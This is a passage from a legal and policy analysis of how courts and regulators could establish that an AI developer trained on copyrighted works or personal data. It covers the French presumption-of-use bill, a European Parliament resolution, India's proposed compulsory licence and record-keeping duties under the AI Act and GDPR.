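The text can also be read more narrowly. A company could argue that EU copyright law doesn't govern copies made in Singapore, so a policy of complying with it requires nothing there. Recital 106 contradicts this, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not create a duty by itself. Under Recital 108, the Act leaves the EU's copyright rules unchanged, so even on the wider reading, the Cork newspaper could not use Article 53 to sue for infringement over copies made in Singapore. The AI Office could fine the company,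 but the newspaper would receive no compensation.

### Presuming that the developer used a work

A French bill would help the newspaper more directly. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would apply to civil cases about works protected by copyright or related rights. If a clue about an AI system's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the provider used a work, the court would have to presume this use unless the provider proves otherwise.

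The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on bills, explains how this would work in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026). It considers one clue sufficient and gives as examples the system's answers, technical reports, scientific articles, the provider's public statements and documents from foreign lawsuits. The provider can respond with its own evidence or ask for a court-appointed expert, who would work under rules that protect trade secrets.

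The presumption covers only whether the provider used the work. Before the claimant can win, the judge still has to decide whether that use involved copying, whether the provider had lawful access, and whether the rightsholder had opted out.

Supporters point out that only the developer knows what it trained on. The Sénat wants to give both sides a fair chance in court, and hopes the threat of litigation will push them to negotiate now that national talks have failed. The French law journal editorial *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026) argues that secrecy about training data makes the right to a legal remedy useless.

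The most serious objection is that the presumption could lead to false accusations. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that a resemblance between a work and an output could trigger the presumption, although works in the same genre nearly always resemble each other. The text adopted by the Senate neither mentions resemblance nor excludes it.

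A membership test could cause the same problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 Irish articles, only 38 of the test's 128 positive reports were correct. An Irish civil court would not accept such a report as proof, because the court requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A French judge might still find it plausible that the developer used the article. A developer with complete records could then use them to refute the 90 false reports, while one without records could lose all 128 cases.

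Rudoni considers it impossible to prove that a developer did not use a particular work. He also asks why France needs a presumption, since a claimant can already request a court-appointed expert. But an expert needs something to examine, and if the developer has deleted its records, the court has to decide who loses. The presumption settles that in the claimant's favour. This is fair to a developer that knew it should keep records, but harsher on one that trained its model years ago, because the bill would apply to cases already in progress.

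Several members of the National Assembly tried to raise the threshold:

- Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° 2*, proposed requiring several serious clues that agree with each other.
- Midy (2026), in *Amendement N°97*, wanted the claimant to establish that the work was in the training data. This would remove most of the bill's effect, because the claimant would have to prove almost exactly what the court was supposed to presume.
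- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC6*, proposed several conditions that the claimant would have to meet together, including that the system can reproduce distinctive parts of the work and that the provider has no documentation showing that it excluded the work. A committee rejected this.

Bothorel also proposed deleting the bill's only article. *Amendement N°AC4* repeats the national bar council's objection that EU law already harmonises the field. The Conseil d'Etat had taken the opposite view because EU law generally leaves rules of evidence to the member states, and it cited *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 Court of Justice judgment about a vaccine. That judgment did not allow a rule under which certain facts would always prove that the vaccine had caused an illness, but the French bill lets the provider rebut the presumption.

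The cost to small companies is another concern. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model may know nothing about the training data, yet a claimant could sue it. The Conseil d'Etat replied that the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability. The start-up would still have to pay a lawyer first. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, and the trade association Afnum oppose the bill. Industry groups have also warned that some models could leave France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that the groups did not name any.

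The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes in June (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026). On 18 November the committee voted for a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

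The European Parliament asked for a different trigger in a March 2026 resolution, which passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). A presumption of use would apply to any provider on the EU market that has not fully met the resolution's transparency duties (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). If the rightsholder then won in court, the provider would also pay reasonable legal costs.

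Under this version, the Cork newspaper would have to prove only that the provider's disclosures were incomplete, without any clue about its own articles. This could lead to more false findings than the French bill, but a provider could avoid them by publishing what the law requires. Bothorel proposed something similar for France in *Amendement N°AC9*, which the committee rejected. It would have lifted the presumption for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. The weakness of that approach is that a provider could comply fully without revealing whether it had used a small newspaper.

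The Parliament's resolution is not binding. In its reply, the European Commission promised to look into stronger enforcement for rightsholders and better access to information, but did not mention a presumption.

### A compulsory licence

Many European countries have long charged a levy on blank tapes and discs to pay for private copying, without checking what each buyer copied. India may apply a similar idea to AI. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works without permission, in return for royalties set by law, according to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the royalties would depend on revenue, cover past training too, and be paid through a central body.

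That body would have to establish that a company trained on copyrighted works and how much it earned. The use of copyrighted works is rarely in dispute. Rättzén recounts that OpenAI told the UK's House of Lords that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Accountants can work out how much the company earned. If the royalty were 1% and the company had earned 10 billion rupees, it would owe 100 million rupees whichever books and newspapers it had used.

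The central body faces the question of whose data the developer used again when it divides the money. Paying by each work's effect on the model would require influence estimates, with all their problems. Paying by sales or the number of registered works would be simpler, but a popular novel that no developer had used could earn more than a news archive that all of them had used. The licence also doesn't cover pirated copies, so anyone suing over piracy still has to prove how the developer got the work.

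*Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, describes how the committee rejected both a free exception for data mining, which large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured. Under a compulsory licence, a start-up does not have to negotiate with thousands of publishers, and a royalty on revenue costs it little until it has revenue.

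But creators could not opt out. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* objects to this and says the plan ignores open licences, which let people share work on conditions they choose. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) predicts that the plan will slow innovation and fail creators, and recommends an opt-out for public data and commercial licences for private datasets.

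Australia's government is also considering a statutory licence, among other options. In a letter to the prime minister, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) argued that this would breach international treaties, pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and end the market for voluntary licences. The European Parliament opposes a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment. These are strong objections for anyone who wants to control their work, and making proof easier doesn't resolve them. A royalty also wouldn't help Siobhán Twomey, who wants the model not to reveal her address.

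India's plan has stalled. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the government's committee on AI and copyright had still not prepared its second working paper, due in February. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has issued the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI.

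### Making the missing record the offence

A law can also punish the developer for failing to keep records, whatever the records would have shown. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can already fine a provider that has no technical documentation. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company to "be able to demonstrate" that it follows the regulation's principles. A regulator can penalise a company that cannot, without proving that it mistreated any particular person's data.

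A regulator can easily prove that a record is missing, often from the company's own reply, but proving that a record is false is much harder because it requires independent evidence, such as a website's logs, a former employee's testimony or text extracted from the model. Still, a company that signs a detailed false record takes a greater risk than one that writes "publicly available data", because a single contradiction can expose the false record.

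Developers object to the cost and to revealing trade secrets. Blankvoort and colleagues answer the cost objection by pointing to small open-source teams that published good summaries. A full record of every page takes more work than a summary, but much of it can be automated if the developer starts when it collects the data. Trade secrets are easier to protect if the records go only to a regulator or a court-appointed expert.

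The record should describe where each page came from using facts rather than a country label. If the developer stores each page's web address, collection date, supplier and place of copying, a copyright court and a privacy regulator can each apply their own test for linking data to a country. A label such as "Irish" would be useless to either of them if its test differed from the one the developer had used.

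The penalty for missing records also has to be large enough to make deleting them unprofitable. If honest records would expose a company to €40 million in damages, and the maximum fine for having none is €15 million, the company saves €25 million by deleting them. The Parliament's proposed presumption would remove that advantage, because the company would face the fine and probably the damages too.

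The AI Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from keeping the technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary.

### One model with no training records

Suppose a company in Singapore releases a chatbot in January 2026 and sells it in the EU, where the company has no office. It trained the model in Singapore, deleted the data and kept no logs or checkpoints. The Cork newspaper believes the company used its archive, and Ms Twomey fears that the model contains her address.

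The authorities would have to meet different standards of proof. An Irish civil court asks what is more likely than not. When the European Commission fines a company under competition law, it needs precise and consistent evidence, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The EU courts would probably require much the same for fines under the AI Act. This is what an authority or court could realistically establish within a year:

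| Question | What could be established | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company offer the model in the EU? | Yes, with a test purchase | Practically certain |
| Did it keep the required documentation? | No, from its own reply | Enough for a fine |
| Does it have a copyright policy? | Whether one exists, but probably not whether the company followed it | Enough for a fine if there is none |
| Did it collect the newspaper's pages? | Yes, if its own crawler appears in the newspaper's logs | More likely than not |
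| Did it train on them? | Only if the model reproduces long, unusual passages found nowhere else | More likely than not |
| Would a French court presume that it did? | Yes, if the bill were law and the newspaper had a clue | Plausible, and the company could not rebut it |
| Would the Parliament's presumption apply? | Yes, if the company had not published the required information | Proof of the missing disclosure |
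| What would it owe under a licence like India's? | A share of its revenue | Ordinary accounting evidence |
| Do the weights hold Ms Twomey's address? | Yes, if someone extracts it; otherwise only that the company has not shown the model to be anonymous | More likely than not for extraction |

The AI Office has the easiest case because the Act requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative there who keeps a copy of the documentation, so the office knows whom to ask. If the company never appointed a representative, or the representative doesn't have the documentation, that is a breach in itself. The office sent its first formal requests only in August 2026, so it is hard to say how long a full case will take.

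The privacy case might take longer. The company has no establishment in the EU, so the Irish regulator would first have to show that the GDPR applies under Article 3(2). If it did, it could find against the company because the company could not document where its data came from. The regulator would not need to extract any training data from the model.

The newspaper would have the most difficulty, even with the French presumption. According to the Conseil d'Etat, the newspaper could sue in France over a model trained abroad, but only for damage suffered in France. The court would presume that the company had used the archive, and the company would have no records to disprove this. But if all the copying took place in Singapore, the presumed use might not infringe French copyright. The newspaper would then have to show that the chatbot's answers or the model's weights contained copies of its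 articles, as GEMA did with song lyrics in Munich, so it would still need to extract text from the model.

Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU could also be difficult. The AI Office's power to restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market is a more credible threat. The office could use this power because the documentation is missing, without learning whether the training data included the Cork report.
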